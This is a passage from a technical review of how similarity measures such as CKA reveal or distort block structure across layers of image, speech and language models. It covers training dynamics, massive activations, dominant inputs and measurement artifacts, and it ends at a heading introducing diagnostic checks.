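Layers thus become less alike during training in Pythia-1.4B, as they do in the image transformer, but not in the OLMo-2 models. Timing could explain part of this difference. The image model changed most at the start of training, and the first trained checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B comes after 21 billion tokens, when an early decline could already be over. But this explanation doesn't work well for the 13B model, whose untrained version already had about the same gap as the finished one. The studies also differ in what they recorded, with one using a single token per image and the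 other using averages over whole passages.

Two other studies of language models found a decline during training. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four copies of a 14-layer model with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of text. One copy started from random weights, and the other three had already been trained on symbolic tasks, such as formal logic. When the researchers computed CKA on the last token of 15,000 passages, nearly every pair of layers in all four copies scored high at the first checkpoint shown, and distant layers became less alike later. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the average linearity score of the residual stream also declined during pretraining in every model they followed.

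Most of the evidence therefore suggests that layers often become less similar during training, at least after the first checkpoints. That evidence comes mainly from small models, however, and OLMo-2 is an exception. Gahtan and colleagues don't attribute the contrast between OLMo-2 and Pythia to any single feature of the models. Training also had the opposite effect in the smaller Qwen3.5 models, whose layers became much more similar than they were at initialization. If a model's layers become more similar very early and less similar later, the apparent trend depends on when researchers first measure similarity.

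All these studies compare two layers at the same point in training. Diehl Martinez and colleagues instead used CKA to compare a layer's updates at each checkpoint with its updates at the end of training. After 20 percent of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had average scores of about 0.8 for MLP updates and 0.7 for attention updates. In the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, the averages were around 0.5.

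These scores must reach 1 at the last checkpoint, because each layer is then compared with itself. A rising curve therefore shows when a layer settles, but does not measure its similarity to adjacent layers. Layers can become less similar to each other while each approaches its own final state, and this may well happen in Pythia models.

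## Blocks in layer-by-layer similarity matrices

A similarity matrix shows at which depth a model's layers change, while its average shows only how alike they are overall. If the arrangement of the inputs changes abruptly after layer 5, layers 1 to 5 form one bright square on the diagonal, the later layers form another, and the cells that compare the two groups are dark. Researchers often interpret such blocks as stages of computation, and some block boundaries match independent evidence about what the layers do. Others depend on the recording site, the measure or the input text, and some well-supported stages have no visible boundary.

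### Kinds of pattern

A smooth band along the diagonal means that the geometry changes gradually from layer to layer, with no sharp jumps. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports such a band for LLaDA-8B-Instruct in both linear CKA and sample-wise cosine similarity. Nearby layers in this model therefore preserve the directions of the vectors as well as their relative positions.

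A band around the diagonal can widen with depth. If unrelated updates accumulate, an earlier layer i and a later layer j have a CKA of i/j. Layer 8 then scores at least 0.8 with layers 7 to 10, and layer 24 with layers 20 to 30. If the colour scale shows all scores above 0.8 as equally bright, this smooth band can look like a block in the later layers.

One large block means that the geometry barely changes over much of the model's depth. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) found this in ECG-JEPA, a transformer for heart recordings. Blocks 1 to 10 were nearly identical, but the embedding layer and final block differed from them. The CKA scores use an RBF kernel with a bandwidth of 1.0. If that is an absolute distance and not a multiple of the median distance, the kernel itself could produce the block. When a layer places inputs much more than 1 apart, their kernel values are near 0, so the kernel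 matrix is close to the identity matrix. CKA between any two such layers is then close to 1, whatever the layers contain.

Two blocks indicate one abrupt change between layers. The masked diffusion model in *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* is an extreme case, with CKA dropping to 0.162 between layers 5 and 6. Average CKA is 0.808 within layers 1 to 5, 0.998 within layers 6 to 12, and 0.060 between the two groups. LLaDA is also a masked diffusion model but has a smooth band, so the method of generation doesn't determine the pattern.

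When a matrix has three blocks, the middle one is usually long and the outer two short. The first and last blocks can also resemble each other, which brightens the two off-diagonal corners of the matrix and suggests that the geometry changed and then partly changed back. Usama and Jung (2026) report this in *Beyond Adjacent Layers* for Qwen2.5-7B, where layers 0–2 and 19–27 group together even though the layers between them differ. A few very large components that appear early and disappear late could cause this pattern.

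A checkerboard pattern, like the grid that Kornblith and colleagues found, usually appears because the researcher recorded activations at more than one kind of site. It contains little information about depth, and it disappears if the researcher records at only one kind of site.

### Image networks

The term "block structure" comes from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, a study of residual image networks (ResNets). For the workshop version, *Uncovering How Neural Network Representations Vary with Width and Depth*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained networks with 32 to 164 layers at standard width, and shallower ones up to ten times as wide. They trained each configuration ten times on small photographs, using a different random seed each time. The similarity matrices of the smaller networks showed only a checkerboard pattern. As the networks became deeper or wider,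 a large block appeared, mostly in the last two of their three stages, which are groups of layers that work at the same image resolution.

The block's size and position varied between seeds, but Nguyen and colleagues found one in every run of the deep and wide networks they compared. Wide networks without residual connections had one too, so the accumulation of residual updates can't be the general explanation. When they trained the same networks on fewer images, blocks appeared at widths that had shown none before. They concluded that blocks arise when a network has a large capacity relative to its training set, and traced them to a single dominant principal component that the layers pass along.

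These blocks are unlikely to be stages that every network has to go through. When Nguyen and colleagues compared copies of a network trained from different starting weights, layers outside the block were somewhat similar between copies, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. Each layer in the block also still applied a nonlinear function to its input, since its units switched off about as often as units elsewhere in the network.

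In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to image transformers. They compared ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, which have 24 and 32 blocks, with two ResNets. They also recorded normalization outputs and activations inside the MLPs, which gave ViT-L/16 more than 140 recording points. The transformers' similarity matrices showed a fine, fairly uniform grid, with high similarity between early and late layers. The ResNets' matrices showed distinct lower and higher stages. Some of this division probably comes from the architecture, because a ResNet changes its resolution and width between stages, while a transformer keeps its width throughout.

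A direct comparison of the two kinds of network showed that their representations also change at different rates from layer to layer. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the transformer's layers were less similar to any ResNet layer. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly process the CLS token, which the ResNet lacks.

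To test whether residual connections cause the uniform pattern, they trained several transformers, each without residual connections in one block, so that the block's output replaced its input instead of being added to it. The similarity matrix split at that block, and the layers before it had very little similarity to the layers after it. Performance fell by only 4 percent when the block was in the middle of the model. Researchers can thus create a sharp boundary at a depth they choose by removing the residual connections there, and the model still performs nearly as well.

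### Language and speech models

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, found that fine-tuning can turn a smooth band in the similarity matrix into blocks. They fine-tuned the pretrained language encoders RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA on twelve language-understanding tasks for up to 10,000 steps each. They computed CKA only on the CLS token's representations.

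Before fine-tuning on RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity between layers of the 24-layer ALBERT fell gradually with the distance between them. Afterwards, roughly the first 10 layers formed one block and the last 14 another. The early layers still resembled those of the original model, but the later ones resembled none of its layers. The boundary therefore marks the depth at which fine-tuning had largely changed the representation of the one token compared here, though other tokens may change at a different depth.

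Nearly all the fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models had two blocks. The blocks were often sharper in RoBERTa, and Phang and colleagues suggest that ALBERT's representations can't change as abruptly between layers because all its layers share the same weights. ELECTRA had faint blocks on a few tasks and mostly none on the others. This may be because it was pretrained to detect replaced tokens, while the other two were pretrained to predict masked ones.

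Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for blocks in Pythia, a family of text-generating models, in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, layers were gradually less similar the farther apart they were, but they also formed three groups: the first three layers, the final layer alone, and everything in between. The researchers used an unbiased estimator of CKA, so small batches are unlikely to have caused the blocks.

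Blocks also appeared when Brown and colleagues compared the 6.9-billion-parameter model with versions that had 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, and the intermediate layers of these models were substantially similar. In the ResNets, by contrast, the contents of the block were specific to one copy. Similar-looking blocks can therefore contain representations that are specific to one training run or shared by several models. Pythia-2.8B was an exception, because its early group had two layers instead of three and its intermediate layers had little in common with those of any other Pythia model of at least 1 billion parameters.

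Speech models can also have two blocks. In *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) studied the base (12-layer) and large (24-layer) versions of wav2vec2 and wavLM on recordings of 35 spoken words. The first block covered two thirds to three quarters of the layers, and the second usually covered the last four or five. All four models had already been fine-tuned to recognize these words, so the late block may have the same origin as the one in RoBERTa and ALBERT, but the study includes no matrices from before fine-tuning to test this. When the researchers deleted layers, the models kept performing well only while parts of both blocks remained.

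The largest comparison of language models is more recent. Usama and Jung computed CKA matrices for thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters and counted the pairs of layers that scored at least 0.8. Non-adjacent pairs outnumbered adjacent ones by 3.6 to 15.9 times, which they present as evidence that similarity is not a local phenomenon. But a 36-layer model has 595 non-adjacent pairs and only 35 adjacent ones, so even a modest share of the distant pairs produces a high ratio. A better comparison is with the number of pairs that would pass the threshold if unrelated updates accumulated:

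| Model | Layers | Non-adjacent pairs | Measured at 0.8 or above | Expected from accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 595 | 555 | 87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 465 | 376 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 465 | 182 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 351 | 125 | 46 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 595 | 114 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 1,081 | 200 | 172 |

SmolLM3 and LLaMA-3.1 have far more similar pairs of layers than expected from accumulation, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-14B have only slightly more. The scores may also be too high, because Usama and Jung used the ordinary CKA formula with 512 passages, far fewer than the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B's layers. If variance were equal in every direction, unrelated layers would score about 0.875, which is above the threshold. The actual bias is smaller, but measuring it would require debiased scores.

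### Sublayer outputs and the accumulated stream

A matrix of updates can have sharp blocks where a matrix of the residual stream has none. Suppose that layers 1 to 10 all write the same update u, which differs from input to input, and that layers 11 to 20 all write another update v. Let u and v be uncorrelated but have the same covariance matrix. A matrix of the updates then has two perfect squares, with scores of 1 inside them and 0 between them. The stream, if it starts at zero, is 10u after layer 10 and 10u + kv after layer 10 + k, so

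CKA(10, 10 + k) = 100 / (100 + k²).

The similarity of the residual stream is 0.99 between layers 10 and 11, 0.80 between layers 10 and 15, and 0.50 between layers 10 and 20. It falls gradually, even though what the layers add to the stream changes completely after layer 10.

The similarity matrix for the residual stream can also show a block when the matrix for the layer updates does not. If one layer adds an update ten times as long as each of the six unrelated updates that follow, the states before and after those six layers still have a CKA of about 100/106, or 0.94. A sharp edge in a stream matrix usually indicates one very large update. The bright square after it shows that this update persists in the stream, not that the later layers add similar updates.

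Two recent studies measured activations outside the residual stream itself. One is *CAST*, in which Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) recorded states after layer normalization and before the residual addition. They ran Wikipedia text through GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, then computed CKA with an RBF kernel. They divide the layers into three phases, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialization.

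A second measurement supports the boundary between the first and second phases better than the one between the second and third. Fu and colleagues fitted a linear map from each layer's input to its output and counted the singular values above a threshold, as an indication of how many directions the layer preserves. In the 12-layer GPT-2, numbered from 0, this count falls from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3. It then rises steadily to 756 at layer 11, with no jump where a third phase would begin. The count also depends heavily on the threshold, ranging from 64 to 507 at layer 3 in their sensitivity test. The more specific roles they list for GPT-2's layers, such as "syntax analysis", come from earlier research, not these measurements.

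*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the most recording sites, eleven per layer. Six are in attention: the normalized input, the query, key and value projections, and the result before and after the output projection. The other five are the MLP's normalized input, its two inner projections, their combined result, and its output. For a 32-layer model, this gives a matrix with 352 rows. None of these sites is the raw residual stream, except for some in one model, OLMo 3.

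Lee and colleagues compared six base models with versions trained further in reasoning. They kept the highest 10 percent of scores in each row of the CKA matrix, measured how similar the rows were to one another, and reduced the result to one coordinate per site. Sites that resemble the same parts of the model get similar coordinates. After aligning the coordinates for each pair of models and averaging over the eleven sites in each layer, they calculated how far each layer had moved.

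The overall profiles changed little, but the movement peaked in a limited run of layers in each model. These runs covered 15 to 35 percent of the model, and their layers moved on average 1.29 to 2.69 times as far as the others. The runs show where two models differ, so they are not blocks in the usual sense of groups of similar layers.

To test whether the location mattered, the researchers copied the weights of these layers from each reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model of the same design. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points, whereas copying the same number of other layers lowered it on average. This is unusually direct evidence that an analysis based on CKA can find layers with a particular function. However, the result depended on the extra processing. Accuracy was lower in all 18 comparisons when they instead copied the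 layers where the rows of the CKA matrix had changed most.

### How researchers draw the boundaries

Many researchers identify blocks by eye, but some use a rule. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) treats each row of the CKA matrix as a vector and computes the distance between the rows of successive layers. Large peaks in this distance mark the block boundaries. Because each row contains a layer's similarity to every layer in the model, this method can detect a change that barely affects the CKA score between two neighbouring layers.

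Placing block boundaries where the distance between adjacent rows peaks favors early layers. In a 32-layer residual stream that starts at zero and receives unrelated updates, there are no blocks, yet the distance is 0.93 between layers 1 and 2, 0.22 between layers 16 and 17, and 0.11 between layers 31 and 32. A peak after the first layer or two is therefore expected even without a block boundary, and is evidence of one only if it exceeds this baseline.

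Clustering algorithms have a different weakness, since the researcher may have to choose the number of groups. Usama and Jung choose it based on how much they want to shrink the model. To halve a 28-layer model, they set the number to 14, and the algorithm returns 14 groups whether the matrix has two blocks or none. This is reasonable for compression, but the number of groups doesn't show how many stages the model has.

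Lee and colleagues selected the longest run of layers whose smoothed movement reached 70 percent of the peak. For the Llama model, this gave 15 of 32 layers. They considered that too many to copy, so they raised the threshold to 85 percent and got eight. The width of the span therefore depends partly on the threshold, although the peak comes from the data.

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) divides three models into phases at fixed fractions of their depth, with the first phase ending a quarter of the way through. In GPT-2, the layerwise cosine similarity in this phase was between 0.35 and 0.55. With random embeddings it exceeded 0.92 at every layer, so the low early values are not just a property of random high-dimensional vectors. This control supports the existence of an early phase but doesn't show exactly where it ends.

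### Do blocks correspond to stages of computation?

Testing this requires evidence about what layers do that doesn't come from a similarity matrix. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four stages, based on experiments with GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. They deleted layers, swapped neighbouring ones, measured where attention goes, and converted intermediate states into predictions of the next token. Their models include Pythia-6.9B, so the stages can be set beside the blocks that Brown and colleagues found in it:

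| Proposed stage | Main evidence | Block in Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Combining tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins predictions; early attention favours nearby tokens | First three layers |
| Building features | Simple classifiers extract more information, but next-token predictions hardly improve | Middle block |
| Forming predictions, from about halfway | Intermediate predictions approach the final one; neurons that promote particular tokens appear | Same middle block |
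| Sharpening predictions at the end | Neurons that suppress tokens become more common than those that promote them | Final layer |

The first and last blocks fit the proposed stages well. Brown and colleagues also suggest that early layers are similar across model sizes because they all combine tokens. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers does severe damage, which supports treating the final layer as distinct. The same swap in GPT-2 leaves most predictions unchanged, so this evidence doesn't apply to every model.

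The blocks don't show the halfway transition. It may change the stream too little to appear in them, as in the example with u and v, where the updates changed completely but the score between neighbouring layers was still 0.99. Csordás and colleagues found a change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B by looking at the updates, whose cosine with the stream went from negative to positive there.

Image transformers have a similar hidden transition. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues compared the length of the stream with the length of each update in ViT-B/16. In the first half of the model, the residual connections mainly preserved the CLS token, while updates contributed heavily to the image tokens. In the second half, the pattern reversed. The CKA matrices of the larger transformers look uniform, so looking for blocks in them would not reveal a transition like this.

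Lad and colleagues warn that their stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that particular kinds of token may progress through the layers differently. Their account therefore would not generally predict a sharp edge in a similarity matrix. A sharp edge also does not establish a stage, since removing one residual connection is enough to create such an edge.

Other attempts to locate stages have placed them at different layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) represents each vocabulary word as a direction at every layer and uses CKA to compare how layers arrange these directions. It checks the resulting boundaries against four other diagnostics on ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first transition is largely complete by layer 4, and the intermediate arrangement lasts until the final layers. The boundaries fall at different depths in other models and are less clear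 in the two Qwen models.

*DOCS* (2025) compares weights instead of activations. The attention value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B form one cluster of similar layers centred around layer 10 and another after layer 21. Gemma-2 and Mixtral models also have two clusters, while Llama-3.1-70B has several. The boundary near layer 21 has no obvious equivalent in the arrangement of vocabulary directions. Both studies can be right because they measure different properties, but neither gives a single division of Llama-3.1-8B into stages.

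### Other measures and other inputs

If a block reflects a general similarity between layers, it should also appear under a measure that gives less weight to the largest distances, such as nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, this measure is the share of its k most similar inputs that two layers have in common. It depends on small neighbourhoods, whereas CKA depends on the overall layout.

The blocks in speech models pass this test. Dorszewski and colleagues found them with CKA, the overlap of eight nearest neighbours, and sample-wise cosine, though they were less distinct with cosine. The paper describes all three measures as unaffected by rotation, but rotation does affect cosine. Cosine would show weaker blocks if vectors change direction somewhat within a block while the inputs keep their relative positions.

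In text-generating models, nearest neighbours change more steadily with depth. Wolfram and Schein (2025) studied 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They took each layer's activations at the last token of 2,048 web texts and found the ten nearest neighbours of each text. When they compared two models, layers at similar relative depths shared the most neighbours, so the highest scores formed a diagonal in the similarity matrix. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

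Yet Usama and Jung found that most pairs of distant layers had a CKA of at least 0.8 in models including Llama-3.1-8B. A few large components may dominate CKA, so it can stay high when the overall layout is similar, even if local neighbourhoods change completely. The two studies also used different texts, and only one averaged over tokens, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference in their results. Wolfram and Schein note that several earlier studies, including Brown and colleagues', used measures that did not reveal the diagonal pattern.

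Different inputs can change the similarity matrix even when the measure is the same. Gahtan and colleagues averaged over passages, as Usama and Jung did, but used 10,000 of them and got a mean CKA of 0.68 for the whole Llama-3.1-8B matrix. Usama and Jung found that 407 of 496 layer pairs scored 0.8 or higher. A matrix with that many high scores could have a mean of 0.68 only if those pairs barely reached 0.8 and the rest averaged less than 0.1. The sample size, the choice of text, or both must have affected the scores considerably.

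Lee and colleagues tested the effect of inputs directly. They used 87 mathematics problems to locate the span of layers that had moved most, then repeated the analysis with harder competition problems. The new span overlapped the original in two of the six pairs of models with problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and in none with problems from 2025. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* also compares cosine scores between adjacent layers on three sets of arithmetic and word problems, but the sets are too alike to show whether LLaDA's smooth band would persist on ordinary prose.

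## How a few large directions or tokens can decide the score

Two layers can have a CKA of 0.99 when they agree on one direction and nothing else. Because CKA weights each pair of principal components by their variances, the other pairs are negligible when the first component has nearly all the variance in both layers. The score then reduces to

CKA ≈ ⟨u₁, v₁⟩²,

the squared correlation between the two first components. It depends on a single number per input at each layer, however many dimensions the layers have.

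A layer's first component can largely determine CKA even when it has only half the variance. Suppose 100 other components share the rest equally, with 0.5 percent of the variance each. If the first components of two such layers match perfectly and all the others are unrelated, CKA is 0.5² / (0.5² + 100 × 0.005²), or 0.99.

The Procrustes cosine, which Cloos and colleagues call normalized Bures similarity, is less dominated by large components. When noise of equal variance replaces component k, whose variance is λₖ, only that component drops out of the match, because with many inputs the noise hardly correlates with the others:

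CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Procrustes cosine ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ

Losing a component lowers CKA by an amount quadratic in the component's variance, while the drop in the Procrustes cosine is linear. In the example above, losing all 100 small components lowers the Procrustes cosine to 0.5 but CKA only to 0.99. The linear rule also fitted the monkey brain recordings well.

Some researchers convert the Procrustes cosine to an angle and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Losing a component with 1 percent of the variance then lowers the score to 0.91 instead of 0.99. This makes small losses easier to see, but it doesn't change which pairs of layers rank highest.

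### Dominant images in ResNets

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the blocks in deep and wide ResNets to a small number of images. They measured how far each test image lay along the first principal component of the layers inside a block. Most images had small values, but a separate group had values orders of magnitude above the median, and that group contained the same images throughout the block.

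These dominant images looked alike within each network. They had blue backgrounds in one copy of ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another copy trained from different starting weights. In networks trained on tissue scans, the dominant images shared other simple features, such as large dark spots.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the images caused the blocks by leaving them out and recomputing CKA with the same trained networks. The block disappeared in all three copies of ResNet-164 they examined when they left out the most dominant 10 percent of images. In one copy, leaving out 1 percent was enough. In two other large networks, they kept all the images but removed the first component from every layer, which greatly weakened the blocks.

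The blocks do reflect something the networks learned. Dominant images produced much longer activation vectors than typical images, and these vectors pointed in similar directions. The copy that responded most to blue backgrounds had an even stronger response when the researchers filled a whole image with the blue of one background pixel. A plain white image had much less effect on it.

The dominant images also explain why layers inside the block differ so much between copies of a network. Suppose 2 percent of the images dominate one copy and a different 2 percent dominate another, so that the squared correlation between their first principal components is about 0.0004. CKA between the copies would be close to 0 even if both arranged the other 96 percent identically.

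A similar change can happen within one training run. In a ResNet-110, the heatmap looked much the same from epoch 20 to epoch 300, while the dominant images kept changing. A block can therefore look stable while the layers' representations are still changing.

Networks can also perform just as well without the block. Nguyen and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty that applied whenever a layer's first principal component explained more than 20 percent of the variance. The block disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, from 74.1 to 75.1 percent for a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100. They caution that the penalty may have had other effects, so the gain doesn't show that blocks are harmful.

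Changing the kernel does not solve the problem. Linear CKA produced the strongest blocks, but dominant images also affected CKA with an RBF kernel and with a cosine kernel, which ignores vector length. Removing these images made the large blocks disappear with every kernel tested.

### Massive activations in language models

In language models, the extreme vectors usually belong to particular tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a single value in the residual stream massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short sentence were massive. They occurred in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occurred only at the first token, while Mistral-7B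 also had them at other punctuation and at words such as "of".

Massive activations appear suddenly and then hardly change. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the whole vector of a token with massive activations also keeps nearly the same direction and length through the middle layers, and that this vector is similar across inputs.

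The model depends on these values even though they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, the model's predictions collapsed, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. They conclude that massive activations work as fixed biases, and they trained a model without massive activations by giving attention explicit biases. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead gave small models a separate, protected channel for their output, but the massive activations reappeared inside it.

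How much a constant like this affects CKA depends on what the rows of the activation matrix represent:

- If every row is the first token of a different passage, the massive activation is nearly the same in all rows, and centering removes most of it.
- If the rows include every token, the first tokens lie far from all the others. Suppose each passage has 1,000 tokens and the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as the rest. The direction that separates first tokens from the others then has 99.9 percent of the variance.
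- If each row is the average over a passage, the massive activation is divided by the passage's length. A value of 2,500 adds 25 to the average of a 100-token passage but only 5 to that of a 500-token passage. The leading component may then largely reflect how long the passages are.

When each token is a row, all layers with the massive activation have nearly the same first component, which indicates little more than whether a token comes first. Any two of these layers therefore have a CKA close to 1, however much the representations of the other 999 tokens in each passage differ between them. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations last from layer 2 to layer 30, this could make almost the entire similarity matrix one bright block.

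Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a related result for a single sequence without centering. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Projecting every vector onto the first token's direction captures all of M and some share α of R, which is larger if the other vectors line up with the first. The leading singular direction must capture at least as much, so its share of the total is at least

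(M + αR) / (M + R).

If M is 99 times R, one direction has at least 99 percent of the total even when α is 0. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured values were close to this bound.

They also tested the cause directly by removing only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3-8B. The token's vector then stayed within about twice the length of the others, and the middle layers no longer collapsed onto one direction. Most attention heads in the unaltered model concentrate on the first token, but they stopped doing so after this change.

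Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the middle layers as a phase in which the model compresses its representations and mixes less information between tokens. The change in attention supports treating this as a real phase. But the measured compression comes mainly from one token's row of the matrix, so it is weak evidence that the other tokens' vectors lie in fewer directions.

The first token can still dominate an average taken over a whole passage. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averages over all tokens had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs. The researchers traced this to one early token and excluded the first position from the averages.

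### How many components SVCCA keeps

SVCCA gives equal weight to every component it keeps, but the number it keeps depends on the variance. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted the components needed to explain 50, 70 and 90 percent of the variance in the residual stream at nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences.

| Model | Layer | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
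| Qwen2.5-1.5B | First | 184 | 399 | 835 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Middle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Last | 9 | 50 | 452 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 373 | 789 | 1,722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middle | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last | 35 | 187 | 1,119 |

In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one component explains at least 90 percent of the variance. If it explains 99 percent, SVCCA keeps only that component, and the SVCCA score for two such layers is a single correlation. If it explains just under 99 percent, SVCCA may keep two or three components.

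If the dominant component held 95 percent of the variance, SVCCA might need hundreds of small components to reach its 99 percent threshold. It would then give the dominant component no more weight than any other in its average, but CKA would still depend almost entirely on that component.

Llama-3.1-8B shows no such collapse in the table, although its first token has a very long vector. This is probably because Llama's tokenizer puts a special token at the start of every text, so the first token is never one of the recorded words. Qwen2.5 has no such token by default, so the first word of a sentence can itself have massive activations. Li and Subramani found the same collapse in GPT-2 and Pythia, which also lack a default starting token.

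### Removing the first token or the largest components

Gahtan and colleagues tested how much these extremes affect their CKA results for sixteen language models by comparing their usual passage averages with several alternatives. One used only the second token of each passage. Another divided every token's vector by its length before averaging, so that no token could dominate the average. The others kept the ordinary averages but removed the largest principal component, or the largest three, from each layer.

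The table gives their results for six models, converted to the average CKA over the whole similarity matrix. The second column gives the largest relative length of the first token's vector at any layer.

| Model | First token's relative length | Standard average | Second token only | Normalized tokens | Top component removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
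| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In the four models with the longest first tokens, normalization made the layers look more alike. This is consistent with the examples above, because a dominant component raises the score only between layers that share it. If half the layers have the component and the other half don't, the scores between the two halves are near 0, and the whole matrix averages about 0.5 even if the layers within each half are identical.

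This kind of effect probably explains why Gemma-3-12B had an exceptionally low average score under the standard method, since its average rose under all four alternatives. The effect isn't built into the architecture, because in untrained copies of Gemma-3-4B the first token's vector was not longer than the others, and normalizing the tokens made no difference.

In OLMo-2-7B, the first token's vector is only slightly longer than the others. As expected, normalizing the token vectors left the average similarity unchanged at 0.88.

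Using only the second token also removes nearly all context, so the drop from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3.5-9B doesn't show that the first token had inflated the standard score. Normalizing the tokens is a better control, and it raised the average to 0.93.

Removing the largest component affects these models differently from ResNets. Every average in the table was still 0.74 or higher, and in all sixteen models the layers remained more alike than unrelated updates would make them. So a single component can't explain the high overall similarity between layers in these models. But the averages don't show whether any particular block kept the same boundaries.

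Massive activations can also make separately trained models look alike. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B and found a CKA of 0.99 between middle layers, even though the smaller model solved 24.5 percent of a set of mathematics problems and the larger one 82.9 percent. The high scores came largely from a few dimensions with massive activations. After these dimensions were masked, each layer's best match in the other model was closer to the same relative depth, and the CKA between the two models' last layers was only 0.38.

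Language models tend to develop massive activations at the first token, so two models' dominant components can match even when the models process the rest of the text differently. The opposite happened in the ResNets, where different dominant images made copies of one network look unrelated.

Yang and colleagues also trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one's internal states, with and without the masked dimensions. Accuracy was 11.3 percent when the training objective included them and 5.6 percent when it left them out. Removing massive activations can make a comparison more informative without making similarity a good training target.

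### Large changes in CKA with little change in computation

In 2022, Davari and colleagues showed that they could greatly change CKA scores with little effect on what a network computed. Linear CKA is vulnerable to this because moving a small group of inputs far enough can create a new dominant component.

Suppose a layer has 100 components with equal variance, and its inputs lie at a typical distance of 1 from their center. The next layer moves 1 percent of the inputs by 10 units along a previously unused direction and changes nothing else. If the choice of inputs is unrelated to their earlier positions, the new component has about as much variance as the other 100 combined, and CKA between the two layers is only 0.10.

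All the earlier information is still there, so apart from the effects of normalization, a later layer that doesn't use the new direction receives exactly the same values as before. The mean CCA correlation is 1, and the sample-wise cosine averages about 0.99 because 99 percent of the inputs have barely moved relative to the center.

Moving a few inputs can also make unrelated layers look similar. If two layers each have 100 components, completely unrelated across the layers, and both layers move the same 1 percent of inputs by 10 units, CKA rises from 0 to 0.99, while the mean CCA correlation is only about 0.01, given enough inputs. To tell from a CKA score, high or low, how most inputs behave, a researcher also needs to know how the variance is distributed.

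The first case is less harmless in a transformer because of normalization. A sublayer divides each input vector by its length, so the old features of the moved inputs would shrink to about a tenth of their former size. A researcher would have to run the model to find out whether this matters.

### Telling a general block from an artifact

A bright block may show that layers treat most inputs alike, or only that they share a few extreme inputs. The following checks can distinguish the two:

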